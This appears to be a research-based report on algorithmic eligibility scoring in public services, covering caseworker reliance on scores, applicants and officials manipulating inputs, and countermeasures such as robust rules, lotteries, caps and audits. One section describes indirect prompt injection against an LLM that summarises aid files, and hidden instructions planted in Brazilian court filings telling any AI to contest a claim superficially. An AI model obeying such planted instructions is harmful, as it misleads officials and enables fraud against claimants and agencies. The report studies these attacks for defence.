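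De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance. Douglas County's teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, which left room for debate. The adjudicators in Colorado's trial had no backlog of live claims. In 56 per cent of comparisons, quality reviewers there preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to those the agency had originally sent. They preferred the originals in 26 per cent. The participants may have been unusually skilled, or they may have taken more care because they had more time and knew that researchers were watching. Either way, a pilot can overstate how carefully officials will check an algorithm's output once they have a full caseload.

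Scarcity also affects overrides by limiting what officials can offer. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) used records from homelessness services in St. Louis and found that caseworkers' departures from a rule inferred from past decisions shifted towards whichever kind of housing had free places.

Officials may also follow a score because they fear blame for departing from it. One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a report "because of the score". Allegheny created similar pressure by requiring approval to close flagged cases. In child protection, this pressure tends to favour investigation, since closing a high-scoring case looks bad if the child later comes to harm, while an unnecessary investigation is less likely to attract attention.

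De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an experiment in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Officials who are held responsible for the quality of their decisions, and must justify every one, have a reason to check the evidence. If they must justify only departures from the algorithm's output, disagreeing becomes risky and they have a reason to accept the output.

Hotline workers also get one-sided feedback. They can find out whether an investigation uncovered a problem, but may never learn what happened in a case they closed without an investigation. Grimon and Mills (2025) calculated in *Better Together?* that most children in California with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment, in records for 2014 to 2019, had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. An agency could use later reports to show workers which closed cases they should have investigated,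 and what the score had been at the time.

Officials also learn from the algorithmic errors they notice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same error. Douglas County's caseworkers, for example, often saw scores that they thought exaggerated old problems. They had less opportunity to notice when a score was right and they were wrong.

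### Both problems in one agency

Officials in the same agency can both rely too heavily on scores and disregard them. In Allegheny, mistaken flags seem to have led workers to open investigations that were unlikely to result in services, but workers also closed about a third of all flagged cases. Some of those closures were surely right, since the score covers only part of what matters, but others probably ignored a useful warning.

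UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research on another child-welfare risk tool. In one state, some workers manipulated the tool, and workers also escalated cases involving families they probably would not have considered at risk based on their own judgement. Megan Feely, one of the researchers, says the tool came with no guidance on how to combine a number with professional judgement, so agencies had to work that out themselves.

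Differences between colleagues can produce the same mixture. In a study of a child-abuse hotline, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior workers were far more likely to investigate than junior ones, even after accounting for the score and other features of the case. In Colorado, the model improved the questions of only the two adjudicators who said it often gave them new ideas. Two people are too few for a general conclusion, but the pattern suggests that encouraging officials more strongly to use a tool could help some while leading others to give up better judgements of their own.

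## Manipulated inputs when a score decides

Most of the wrong outputs described so far came from honest mistakes, missing data or software faults, but people can also cause them on purpose. When a score alone decides who gets a benefit, anyone who can change the inputs can change the outcome. If the rule is fixed, they can also work out which inputs to change and by how much.

Scores are open to manipulation because developers usually fit the formula to data from people who had no reason to alter their answers. If poor households in that data rarely own a flat-screen television, the formula will count a television as a sign of wealth. Once a benefit depends on the answer, some owners stop reporting theirs. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census in Indonesia led people to under-report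 ownership by 16 per cent in a follow-up survey.

### A simple model of who manipulates

Suppose that a proxy means test gives a benefit to every household that scores 50 or less, with lower scores for poorer households. A household whose true score *s* is above 50 has to fake *s* − 50 points to qualify. If the benefit is worth *B* and each faked point costs *k*, the household gains from misreporting when

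*B* > *k*(*s* − 50)

The cost can include effort, bribes and the discomfort of lying. With a benefit worth 120 and a cost of 10 a point, faking is worthwhile for anyone within 12 points of the threshold. A household scoring 57 would face a cost of 70 and gain 50 overall, while one scoring 65 would face a cost of 150 for a benefit of 120. Everyone between 50 and 62 is therefore a potential manipulator, although some will be honest and others won't know the formula.

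Doubling the benefit widens this range to 24 points, and doubling the cost narrows it to 6. Punishment also narrows the range. A 10 per cent chance of losing the benefit and paying a fine of 300 lowers the expected gain from faking from 120 to 78, which reduces the range to about 8 points.

A constant cost per point is a simplification. The first few points may only require leaving out a bicycle, whereas later ones might mean hiding a car. Researchers often assume that the total cost rises with the square of the number of points. Doubling the benefit would then widen a 12-point range only to about 17 points.

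### Colombia: officials with the formula

Colombia used a poverty score to decide who qualified for social programmes, including health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that manipulation changed over time. At first, some local politicians influenced when the scoring interviews took place, and more interviews were held around local elections. Politicians could win goodwill this way before a vote without anyone falsifying an answer.

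Local officials then received the formula, and a sharp jump appeared in the distribution of scores, with more households just low enough to qualify than just too high. The timing suggests that knowing the formula led officials to manipulate scores more precisely. Without it, an official can falsify answers but can't tell how many points this will take off, and so can't change just enough of them to bring a household under the line.

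The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. This fits the simple model, because a politician in a close race gains more from each grateful voter. Colombia's officials therefore had a political reason to enter false data, whereas the wrong entries in Dakar looked like honest mistakes. The working-paper version of *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* also reports a smaller jump in municipalities with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation. Perhaps officials there were more likely to be exposed, though such places may differ in other ways.

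The manipulation corresponded to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget, according to Björkegren and colleagues' summary of the study. They also repeat the study's anecdotes about people hiding assets and borrowing children, so officials may not have been the only ones involved.

### Georgia: households that asked for a new score

In the country of Georgia, households themselves seem to have manipulated the inputs. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2022) examines Targeted Social Assistance, a national cash transfer programme. Since 2015 the Social Service Agency has interviewed registered households and calculated a score from their income, spending, assets and composition. Payments fall in steps as the score rises, with a particularly large drop at 65,000.

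The agency reassesses a household when its circumstances change, for example when a child is born or the family buys a car. A household that thinks its score is wrong can also ask for a new interview if at least a year has passed since its last one. The first set of scores was distributed smoothly across every threshold, but the final scores clustered just below 65,000.

Records of why each reassessment took place suggest that household requests caused the jump at 65,000. About 10 per cent of households just below the threshold asked for a new interview, compared with about 30 per cent of those just above. Reassessments that the agency started showed no such jump, and the overall rate did not jump at any other threshold.

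McConnell and Millán-Quijano treat the extra requests as manipulation. But a request is also the lawful way to correct a mistake, and a household wrongly placed just above the line has much more reason to ask than one just below it. The households that responded to the threshold were 59 per cent more likely than others in the sample to own a car or tractor, but tended to earn less. Some may have hidden a tractor at the second interview, while others may have been poor farmers whom the formula had wrongly classed as well off.

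The study covers households near the threshold, which lived on roughly $100 a month, so the money did not go to rich families in either case. The households that McConnell and Millán-Quijano class as manipulators spent most of the extra income on children, and the men in these households worked more in formal jobs. Wrongful payments still use up money and are unfair to neighbours who answered honestly, but they do less harm when they go to people who are nearly eligible.

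### What bunching reveals and when it misleads

Both studies detected manipulation by looking for bunching, an unusual concentration of scores on the side of a threshold that qualifies households for benefits. A poverty score combines many traits, so without manipulation about as many households should fall just above a threshold as just below it. A density test estimates how closely scores are packed on each side and checks whether the difference at the threshold is larger than chance would produce.

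For example, suppose that about 1,000 households would normally have each score, but 1,600 score exactly 50, the highest score that qualifies. If the extra 600 came evenly from the 12 points above, each of those scores would lose only 50 households, so the spike at 50 is much easier to see than the gap above it. The agency also can't tell from this test which households manipulated their scores. About 1,000 of the 1,600 would have scored 50 anyway, so suspending them all would mostly punish honest people.

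Bunching can appear without dishonesty. If 300 of 1,000 households just above the threshold ask for a new interview, and ordinary measurement error puts half of them below it, the group above loses 150 households. A formula that uses only a few traits can also give many households identical scores, which may happen to fall at the threshold. An analyst can investigate the cause by comparing scores from before and after people learned the formula, as in Colombia, or first and final scores, as in Georgia.

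A smooth distribution of scores doesn't prove that people are honest. Applicants who don't know the exact threshold may lower their scores far more than they need to, which spreads those scores out. Changing when interviews take place, as Colombian politicians did, may not leave a jump at the threshold either.

### Inputs that are harder to fake

An agency can make points harder to fake by relying on traits that are difficult to hide, such as the size of a house. It can also take data from independent sources, so that an applicant would need someone else's help to falsify it. Georgia's agency, for example, receives data from other government bodies. But official records miss much of poor people's income. McConnell and Millán-Quijano cite an estimate that at least 35 per cent of people in Georgia do some informal work, which a payroll check would not find.

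Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Niehaus and others, which found that adding poverty indicators can make targeting worse when the officials who apply the rules are corruptible, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. Dropping every indicator that someone could fake would also remove too much useful information from the formula, since people can manipulate most indicators with some effort or expense.

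### Secrecy and its price

Colombia's experience suggests that keeping the formula secret can prevent precise manipulation. But applicants then cannot check whether the agency applied the formula correctly, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is fair. Secrecy can also favour applicants with a friend in the office, because officials who know the formula can still use it, as Colombia's did.

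Outsiders can sometimes work out a secret rule by trial and error. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) repeats a news report about a lender in Africa that used phone records to approve loans. A fraudster spent several months testing the lender's system with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day.

Organisations often respond to manipulation by refitting the formula to newer data, but people then adapt to the new version. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this cycle with parameters chosen to make manipulation a serious problem. Each refitted formula seemed accurate on the data used to build it but failed once people adapted. After 1,000 rounds, refitting was still alternating between two bad formulas.

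### Random selection near the cut-off

Manipulation is so rewarding near a threshold because a one-point change in score can be worth the whole benefit. An agency can reduce that reward by using a lottery for borderline cases. Suppose the benefit is worth 120, and the chance of receiving it falls steadily from 100 per cent at a score of 38 to zero at a score of 62. Each point faked within this 24-point band then raises the expected benefit by 5. If a point costs 10 to fake, nobody gains by faking. Under the simple model, the same is true for any band wider than 12 points.

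Randomising the rule means that some households lose out to slightly better-off ones by chance. Björkegren and colleagues (2020) also object that it undermines a main aim of transparency, that people should know how they are being judged. An agency could meet part of this objection by publishing the odds for each score.

Reducing a benefit gradually also lowers the reward for faking, without a lottery. Georgia's payments already fell in steps, and the jump in reassessments appeared only at the large step. Some manipulation would probably remain under either design, because the first few points may take almost no effort to fake.

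### Scoring that anticipates manipulation

Developers can also choose a formula's weights with manipulation in mind. Björkegren and colleagues tested this approach with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, using an app that imitated digital lenders. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid participants according to predictions of their income, intelligence and other characteristics. The experiment had four steps:

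1. In some weeks, participants received a flat payment however they used their phones. The researchers used this data to fit ordinary rules, each predicting a characteristic from no more than three behaviours.

2. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers varied the behaviour and the amount at random. The more people changed a behaviour in response, the cheaper it must have been to manipulate.

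3. The researchers then fitted "strategy-robust" rules, with weights chosen to predict well after people had responded to them.

4. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that a participant was, for example, a high earner. Participants were randomly assigned an ordinary or a robust rule, and only some saw the formula and a calculator for trying out different behaviour.

Some behaviours were far easier to change than others. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. People also differed in how easily they could manipulate their behaviour, with those at the 90th percentile finding it about twice as easy as those at the 10th.

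In the model behind the robust rules, people change each behaviour by its weight in the formula divided by the cost of changing it. The ordinary rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent. With an estimated cost of 0.035, a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents, which would reduce texts by about three. Manipulation does damage because people respond by different amounts, so the rule partly rewards skill at manipulation. If everyone responded equally, a developer could adjust for the change.

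The table shows the typical error in payments across all the characteristics:

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 per cent. Switching from a secret ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one raised error by only 9 per cent, so anticipating manipulation avoided more than half of the increase caused by disclosure. When the formula was secret, the two rules performed about equally well.

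The experiment is better evidence that robust rules resist manipulation than that they target people well. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. For the income challenge alone, the robust rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also had only a week to respond to each challenge, whereas applicants for a public benefit could have years to learn and much more to gain.

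Few agencies could pay people to manipulate their systems in this way, so a cheaper method of estimating manipulation costs would help. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* describes an attempt to estimate these costs with hypothetical survey questions. In their model, a disclosed rule for predicting income that was built on the survey answers would improve on the ordinary rule by about four-fifths as much as one built on the experiment. For predicting intelligence, the survey-based rule would be no better than the ordinary one.

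### Moving the cut-off

Instead of changing the weights, an agency could make the threshold stricter. If every household can fake a score up to 12 points lower, an agency that wants to help those with true scores of 50 or less can move the threshold to 38. Everyone it wants to help can then reach the threshold, and nobody else can. Bong (2026) proves in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* that when manipulation is equally hard for every household, a single correction of this kind selects exactly the right people.

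The correction relies on eligible people manipulating too. A household with a true score of 45 would have to fake seven points, at a cost of 70, to get the 120 the agency meant it to have, and would get nothing if it answered honestly. Bong's measure of welfare leaves out what people spend on manipulation, so a rule can look ideal while imposing this cost on the people it is supposed to help.

When manipulation is easier for some households than others, no single threshold works for everyone. Suppose that some households can lower their scores by 12 points and others by only four. A threshold of 38 excludes households in the second group with true scores between 42 and 50. Raising it to 46 would admit them, but would also admit households in the first group with true scores of up to 58.

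Bong simulated a programme that helps some people and harms others, such as a credit scheme that leaves some borrowers worse off. Three groups differed in how easily they could manipulate their eligibility. Choosing exactly the right people would have produced a total benefit of about 0.30 in the model's units, and the table shows how much of this each approach lost:

| Aim of the threshold | Share admitted | Lost by admitting people it harms | Lost by missing people it helps | Largest loss in any group |
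|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore manipulation | 87% | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.168 |
| Maximise total benefit | 52% | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Avoid harming anyone | 45% | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.073 |
| Limit the largest group loss | 60% | 0.017 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| Separate threshold for each group | 53% | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

In simulations, ignoring manipulation lost almost half of the possible benefit, and every correction recovered most of that loss. The corrections differed in who bore the remaining loss. The threshold that avoided harm missed twice as much benefit as the threshold that maximised total benefit, mainly among people who found manipulation hard. Separate thresholds for each group did best, but Bong notes that they may face legal obstacles. An agency that misjudged how hard manipulation was for each group could also make exclusion worse.

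### When proving need is costly

Other defences can burden honest people too. Suppose an agency demands a certificate that costs every applicant 30. In the simple model, the range in which faking pays narrows from 12 points to 9, but every honest applicant also loses 30. Anyone who would have to spend more than 120, perhaps because they live far from an office or their employer refuses to cooperate, will not apply.

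Sometimes an obstacle improves targeting, because the people who most need help are the most willing to overcome it. Björkegren and colleagues' method can allow for this by giving more weight to behaviour that the intended recipients find easier to change. But an agency would need evidence that its own neediest applicants are more likely to overcome the obstacle, because if better-educated households find forms and documents easier, the same obstacle excludes people who need help.

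A good defence therefore makes false claims harder to make without making true ones harder. If the agency obtains the record directly from the body that holds it, an honest applicant has nothing extra to do, while a dishonest one would have to get the record falsified at its source. For people with no records, the agency needs another way to establish the facts, such as a home visit. The value of a visit depends on whether the official can tell a true account from a false one.

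## Manipulated inputs when an official decides, and the two designs compared

An official who decides each claim can stop a manipulated one, but only if some evidence shows that it is false. Reading the file closely may not be enough, because a careful manipulator makes the documents agree with each other. A forged payslip, for example, will match the false wage on the form. Calling the employer can expose the forgery only if the phone number comes from a company register and not from the payslip.

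Whether an official can detect a manipulated input depends on who controls the evidence. A payroll record from the tax authority can expose an employee who lies about their wage, but not an employer who reports the same false wage to everyone. A landlord's letter proves little if landlord and tenant have agreed on a false rent. Independent evidence helped Allegheny County's hotline workers spot some faulty scores. But manipulation is harder to spot than a software fault because the person behind it is trying to avoid detection.

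To stop a manipulated claim, an official has to check independent evidence, the evidence has to expose the falsehood, and the official has to act on it. Suppose officials check independent evidence for 70 per cent of manipulated claims, the evidence exposes 80 per cent of those, and officials act on 90 per cent of the falsehoods exposed. They stop about half of all manipulated claims (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.50). If a heavy workload means they check evidence for only 14 per cent, they stop about a tenth. If an official takes bribes to let claims through, the official won't act on the evidence, however good it is.

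### When officials read only a summary

Some public bodies now use large language models to prepare files for officials. Red.es, a Spanish public body for digital technology, uses one to summarise technical reports in a grant programme before an official validates them. This saves reading time, but an official who reads only the model's summary of a falsified file has no independent evidence.

Cisneros-González, Ondiviela García and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Municipal Document-Processing Copilots*, tested how often manipulated files misled a prototype assistant for municipal aid claims. The prototype summarised each file, checked it against the rules and proposed a decision for an official. They used the real rules of three aid schemes, including a housing allowance for young people, and ran 3,000 tests with manipulated files and 1,000 with honest ones, using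 four language models.

Without defences, attacks succeeded in 15.8 per cent of tests. Combining several defences reduced attack success to 2.3 per cent, but correct handling of honest files fell from 80.5 to 59.0 per cent. Software that screened the applicant's material before the model read it, used alone, reduced attack success to 5.3 per cent without reducing correct handling.

The difference between screening and the combined defences matters a great deal when most applicants are honest. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 files are manipulated and that the test results apply:

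| | Successful attacks | Honest files with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No defences | 8 | 185 |
| Screening only | 3 | 185 |
| Combined defences | 1 | 390 |

The combined defences stop one or two more attacks than screening alone, but cause mistakes in about 200 more honest files. Some of these mistakes may be minor, since a file counted as correct only if the proposed decision, every eligibility criterion and every item on the document checklist were right. The extra mistakes came from a defence that marks the applicant's text as untrusted, which made honest text harder for the models to read. Cisneros-González and colleagues did not test the other defences together without this one.

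The defences also worked much better against some attacks than others. The figures show how often attacks with each aim succeeded:

| Aim of the attack | No defences | Screening only | Combined defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the file to the wrong place | 38% | 2% | 2% |
| Insert fraudulent payment or contact details | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| Reveal internal decision rules | 17% | 5% | 0% |
| Put false facts in the summary | 8% | 8% | 5% |
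| Mark unmet requirements as met | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| Obtain an unjustified proposal to approve | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 100 tests, so small differences may be due to chance. The most frequent successes were less dangerous than some rarer ones. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 4, sending a file to the wrong place averaged 1, while fraudulent payment details and leaked rules both averaged 4.

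Screening made no difference to false summaries. None of the defences checked the facts in a summary against the applicant's official declaration. The declaration stayed correct in every test, so an official who opened it could have seen the discrepancy. Cisneros-González and colleagues recommend having software make this comparison, but they have not tested it.

No officials took part in the evaluation, so it measured how often the prototype produced a misleading output, not how often an official would have acted on one. The harm scores likewise describe what could follow if an official accepted the output. Attack success rates ranged from 1.9 per cent for the most robust model to 15.1 per cent for the least, so they may not apply elsewhere. The evaluation used a fixed set of attacks, and attackers who adapt to the defences might succeed more often. It appeared in *Street Art & Urban Creativity*,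 which is not a security journal, so specialists in this kind of attack may not have reviewed it.

### Hidden instructions in Brazilian courts

Brazilian courts have found manipulated documents in real cases. In May 2026 a labour court judge in Parauapebas, Pará, fined two lawyers 84,250 reais (about $16,000) for an instruction hidden in their client's claim. The instruction was for any AI system reading the claim to contest it superficially and not to challenge the documents, according to TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem*. Galileu, an assistant that helps Brazilian labour judges analyse filings and draft rulings, flagged the instruction and blocked it. Tarde's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial* reports that the judge imposed the fine after human verification.

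The lawyers deny trying to influence the judge. In O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*, they say they aimed the instruction at the other side's written defence, to protect their client from AI, and that they will appeal. The judge held that the instruction could have affected either the defence or a draft judgment. But Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* notes that the employer never responded to the lawsuit, and the judge found no concrete harm to the proceedings. The case therefore shows that people attempt this kind of manipulation, but not that it works.

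An agency can find a manipulated document without knowing who manipulated it. The bar association suspended both lawyers, then lifted one suspension after a technical check failed to confirm that the lawyer had accessed the electronic case file, according to Centrum.cz's *Advokátky schovaly do soudního spisu tajný příkaz pro soudní AI*. An agency needs a record of who submitted or changed each document, or it may punish the wrong person.

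It also needs someone to check what its software flags. Bonin (2026), in *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*, reports that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice scanned almost 6 million filings. The scan flagged 116 of them, and human reviewers confirmed hidden commands in 40. If the court had punished people based on the scan alone, about two-thirds of the cases would have involved filings in which reviewers had not confirmed a hidden command. Forty filings in almost 6 million is a tiny share, but a scan finds only the kinds of manipulation it can recognise.

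CIJMG (2026), a research centre of the courts in Minas Gerais, argues that judges' own conduct is the most effective barrier to this kind of manipulation. Careful judges can notice when a draft ruling ignores an obvious weakness in a document. But they cannot see hidden text by reading more carefully, and in Parauapebas software found it. A court therefore has reason to use both careful reading and software.

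Fines may deter some attempts. The Parauapebas fine was 10 per cent of the value of the claim, half the legal maximum. If a hidden instruction raised the expected award by 5 per cent of the claim's value, a fine of that size would outweigh the gain only if the court caught more than half of such attempts. The threat of suspension from practice further deters lawyers, but ordinary benefit applicants have no licence to suspend.

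### Officials who manipulate

An official who wants to favour an applicant can override the algorithm, but an override may attract attention. Entering a false fact so that the algorithm recommends approval is safer, because the records will show that the official agreed with the system. A low override rate is therefore not evidence that officials are honest.

Removing the right to override does not solve this problem if officials still enter the data, as Colombia's experience with its poverty score showed. An allocative design protects against dishonest officials only to the extent that its inputs come from other sources.

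Officials can also manipulate a system for the sake of the people they serve. *Matching Design with Algorithms and Applications to Foster Care* (Highsmith, 2025, preliminary draft) models how an agency could place children by combining two rankings of the available foster homes for each child. The child's caseworker provides one, and an algorithm that predicts whether a placement will last provides the other. The agency tries to avoid placing a child in a home if another home ranks higher on both lists.

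Suppose two children need homes and three homes are free. Both caseworkers rank them A, B, C, while the algorithm ranks them C, A, B for both children. Home B is a poor choice by this rule because both rankings put A above it. The agency therefore places the first child in A and the second in C. The second child's caseworker, who ranks C last, can get B instead by reporting that only B is acceptable.

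The caseworker may sincerely believe that B is better for the child, and may be right. But if the algorithm is right, the false report moves the child from the best home to the worst. Highsmith proves that no system following this rule can fully prevent such misreporting. However, the caseworker in the example had to predict what everyone else would report, which is difficult in practice. For one version of the system, Highsmith shows that misreporting has no obvious advantage when homes do not outnumber children, as is usual in foster care.

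### Comparing the damage

Whether officials reduce the damage from manipulation depends on how they treat both manipulated and honest claims. In an example with 1,000 claims, 50 are manipulated. The algorithm stops 20 of these and passes 30. It gets 90 per cent of the 950 honest claims right and the other 95 wrong.

Under allocation, all of these errors stand. The total is 95 + 30 = 125.

Under advice, an official sees each output before it takes effect. Suppose that on honest claims officials have a correction rate *c* of 0.40 and a false override rate *d* of 0.04, and that they stop half of the manipulated claims that passed the algorithm:

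1. They correct 40 per cent of the 95 errors on honest claims, or 38, which leaves 57.

2. They spoil 4 per cent of the 855 right outputs on honest claims, which adds about 34 errors.

3. They stop 15 of the 30 manipulated claims, which leaves 15.

The total is about 106, or 19 fewer than under allocation. The table compares this with officials who stop fewer manipulated claims and officials who spoil more honest ones:

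| | Algorithm's errors left on honest claims | Right outputs spoiled | Manipulated claims paid | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | 95 | 0 | 30 | 125 |
| Advice: officials stop half, *d* = 0.04 | 57 | 34 | 15 | 106 |
| Advice: officials stop a tenth, *d* = 0.04 | 57 | 34 | 27 | 118 |
| Advice: officials stop half, *d* = 0.08 | 57 | 68 | 15 | 140 |

Officials who stop only a tenth of the manipulated claims still make slightly fewer errors than the algorithm alone. Officials who stop half of them but wrongly change 8 per cent of right outputs (*d* = 0.08) make more. Because honest claims are far more common, each percentage point increase in *d* adds between eight and nine errors. To offset that, officials would have to stop nearly another 30 per cent of the manipulated claims that reach them. Telling staff to be more suspicious could therefore increase errors. If officials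 stop half of the manipulated claims, advice produces fewer errors than allocation only while *d* is below about 0.062.

Most of the 19-error advantage in the second row comes from catching manipulation. On honest claims, officials correct 38 errors and add 34, a net gain of four. An agency that tests its officials only on honest mistakes would measure the same *c* and *d* whether they stop half of the manipulated claims or a tenth. To detect the difference, it would have to include manipulated files in the test.

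No field trial has measured how many manipulated claims officials stop. The food-assistance experiment is a poor guide, because its caseworkers had no case file to check and nobody was trying to deceive them. The figure of half may be too high for officials who see only a summary and too low for those who telephone every employer.

The totals also count every error equally. If organised fraudsters claim the largest possible sums, a manipulated claim that gets through may do more damage than an ordinary mistake. If it does more than about twice as much, even officials with a *d* of 0.08 do less harm than the algorithm alone. Giving more weight to wrongful refusals could instead favour the algorithm alone.

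The calculation assumes that officials approve none of the 20 manipulated claims the algorithm has already stopped. A careless official might approve some of them, and a corrupt one might approve them all.

### Fast, uniform failure and scattered failure

The example covers one batch of claims, but manipulators learn from their successes. When a fixed algorithm alone decides, a trick that works once will usually work again, and anyone who hears about it can use it. If 150 more people submit manipulated claims that pass the algorithm, errors under allocation rise from 125 to 275. If officials still stop half of the manipulated claims, errors under advice rise from 106 to about 181. Officials may also notice that dozens of claims contain the same unusual document and then stop more of them.

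Under advice, failures are more scattered because officials differ. Suppose ten officials share the original 1,000 claims, and one is corrupt and lets every manipulated claim through, including those the algorithm would have stopped. If the agency assigns claims at random, this official receives about five of the 50 manipulated claims, and total errors rise only from 106 to about 110. But if applicants can choose their official, all 50 manipulators may choose the corrupt one. All 50 claims then get through, total errors rise to about 141, and advice does worse than allocation.

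Random assignment is therefore an inexpensive way to limit favouritism, but it makes it harder for managers to match complex cases to experienced staff, as they did in Peru. If a small office has only one official who handles a type of claim, a second official elsewhere could decide a random share of those claims.

Advisory systems can also fail in the same way across many cases. If every official relies on the same assistant to summarise files, a trick that fools the assistant may fool the whole office. The agency then still pays officials to decide each case, but loses much of the protection of having different people examine the evidence.

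The people who run an algorithm can manipulate it as well. In Highsmith's model, the agency that matches children to homes could distort its own predictions. Suppose only one child needs a home and the rankings are the same as before. Homes A and C both satisfy the rule, because nobody can move the child to a home that both the caseworker and the algorithm prefer. An agency that wanted C could report that the algorithm had rated A and B unacceptable. The caseworker would have no easy way to tell that somebody had altered the predictions.

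Highsmith proves that, under certain conditions, any reasonable way of combining the two rankings allows such manipulation by the caseworkers or the agency, unless it follows only one ranking. But the proof requires at least two more homes than children, and foster care almost never has a surplus of homes. Highsmith's argument is also theoretical and gives no evidence that agencies have distorted predictions.

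Following only the algorithm's ranking would stop caseworkers from manipulating the match, but it would give whoever controls the predictions power over every placement. A single change to the model could redirect hundreds of children, with no caseworker able to object. Following only the caseworkers' rankings would remove that power but leave more room for poor judgement and favouritism. An agency that combines the two rankings can make distortion harder by recording the algorithm's predictions before caseworkers submit their rankings and giving an independent auditor a copy.

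### Caps and delays

Some manipulation will succeed under either design, so an agency also needs to limit the damage. The simplest way is to cap what it pays before verifying a claim. If the cap is £500, the 30 manipulated claims in the example can cost at most £15,000 in total. The agency might similarly require officials to get a colleague's approval for any payment above a certain amount.

Manipulators can respond to a cap by submitting more claims, so an agency that pays automatically also needs to limit the total number of automatic approvals. If it normally approves 200 claims a day, it could stop automatic approvals at 300 and send the rest to officials. This would contain a trick that spreads quickly. But a factory closure could also push claims above 300, and people who had just lost their jobs would have to wait. The agency therefore needs enough trained staff to handle the overflow.

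A delay gives other checks time to finish. If the agency pays £100 a week and takes six weeks to discover a false claim, it loses £600. A two-week delay before the first payment would reduce that to £400. But if the delay applied to everyone, hundreds of honest claimants would also have to wait so that the agency could save £200 on each manipulated claim. It makes more sense to delay only steps that are risky and seldom urgent. For example, an agency could hold a change of bank details until the claimant confirms it through a telephone number already on file, and continue paying the old account in the meantime. This would address fraudulent payment details, which scored highest for potential harm in the municipal evaluation.

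When an algorithm reduces or stops a benefit, a delay protects the claimant instead. HMRC, for example, now gives a month's notice before suspending Child Benefit, which lets claimants correct a false record before they lose any money.

### Independent record checks

A record check compares what an applicant says with information the applicant did not supply. It can protect an allocative system almost as well as an advisory one, because software can often do the comparison. Suppose a check stops 24 of the 30 manipulated claims that get past the algorithm but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the 855 honest claims that the algorithm gets right. Errors under allocation would then fall from 125 to about 110.

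Officials could use the same check, but it would leave them only six manipulated claims to catch. If they caught half of those, their advantage over the algorithm would shrink from 19 errors to about seven. An agency may therefore gain more from connecting to good records, where they exist, than from adding a human review. For informal earnings and other facts without good records, an official who visits or telephones may be the only source of independent evidence.

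A mismatch does not prove fraud, because the record may be wrong or out of date, as HMRC's Child Benefit checks showed. An agency can reduce the harm from such errors by asking about the mismatch and continuing to pay existing claimants while it waits for an answer.

### Random re-examination

If an agency re-examines a random sample of approved claims, it can catch manipulation that passed every earlier check. Someone who took no part in the original decision should verify the sampled claims with independent evidence. Neither the algorithm nor the original official should influence which claims are sampled, because manipulation that got past them once could also keep a claim out of the sample.

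Suppose the agency re-examines 5 per cent of approved claims and each re-examination has an 80 per cent chance of exposing manipulation. Any one manipulated claim then has a 4 per cent chance of discovery, and the chance of discovering at least one of *n* such claims is 1 − 0.96<sup>*n*</sup>:

| Manipulated claims approved | Chance of discovering at least one |
|---|---|
| 5 | 18% |
| 30 | 71% |
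| 180 | More than 99% |

A trick that spreads through an allocative system is therefore easy to detect, but the agency will probably miss a corrupt official who approves five false claims. It can improve its chances by combining each official's results over time. After an official has approved 60 false claims, the chance of finding at least one is 91 per cent.

The two designs also differ in how easily the agency can find other false claims once it has discovered one. If a trick fooled an algorithm, investigators can search for claims with the same features and may find most of them within days. An official who approved a false claim as a favour may have done other favours that look completely different, so the agency would have to go through that official's other decisions one by one.

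### Reversal

To reverse a decision, an agency has to reconstruct it from the original documents, the data the algorithm received, the algorithm's version and output, and the name of any official who changed the result. With an allocative algorithm, the agency can then correct the false input or faulty rule and recalculate every affected claim. With an advisory algorithm, someone has to reconsider each case, because the official may have had a good reason for the decision that was unrelated to the manipulation.

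Fast recalculation can also repeat the original mistake on a larger scale. If investigators wrongly decide that a certain document indicates fraud, an automatic reversal could take money from everyone who submitted it. An agency could first check a random sample of the affected claims and reverse the rest only after confirming that the decisions were wrong, giving claimants notice and a chance to reply.

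Some damage is permanent. The agency may never recover money from a fraudster who has spent it or left the country, and a late payment does not undo an eviction. Moving a foster child out of a badly chosen home means another placement, and Highsmith notes that repeated placements are strongly associated with trauma and worse outcomes. The harder a decision is to reverse, the stronger the case for checking independent evidence before it takes effect.

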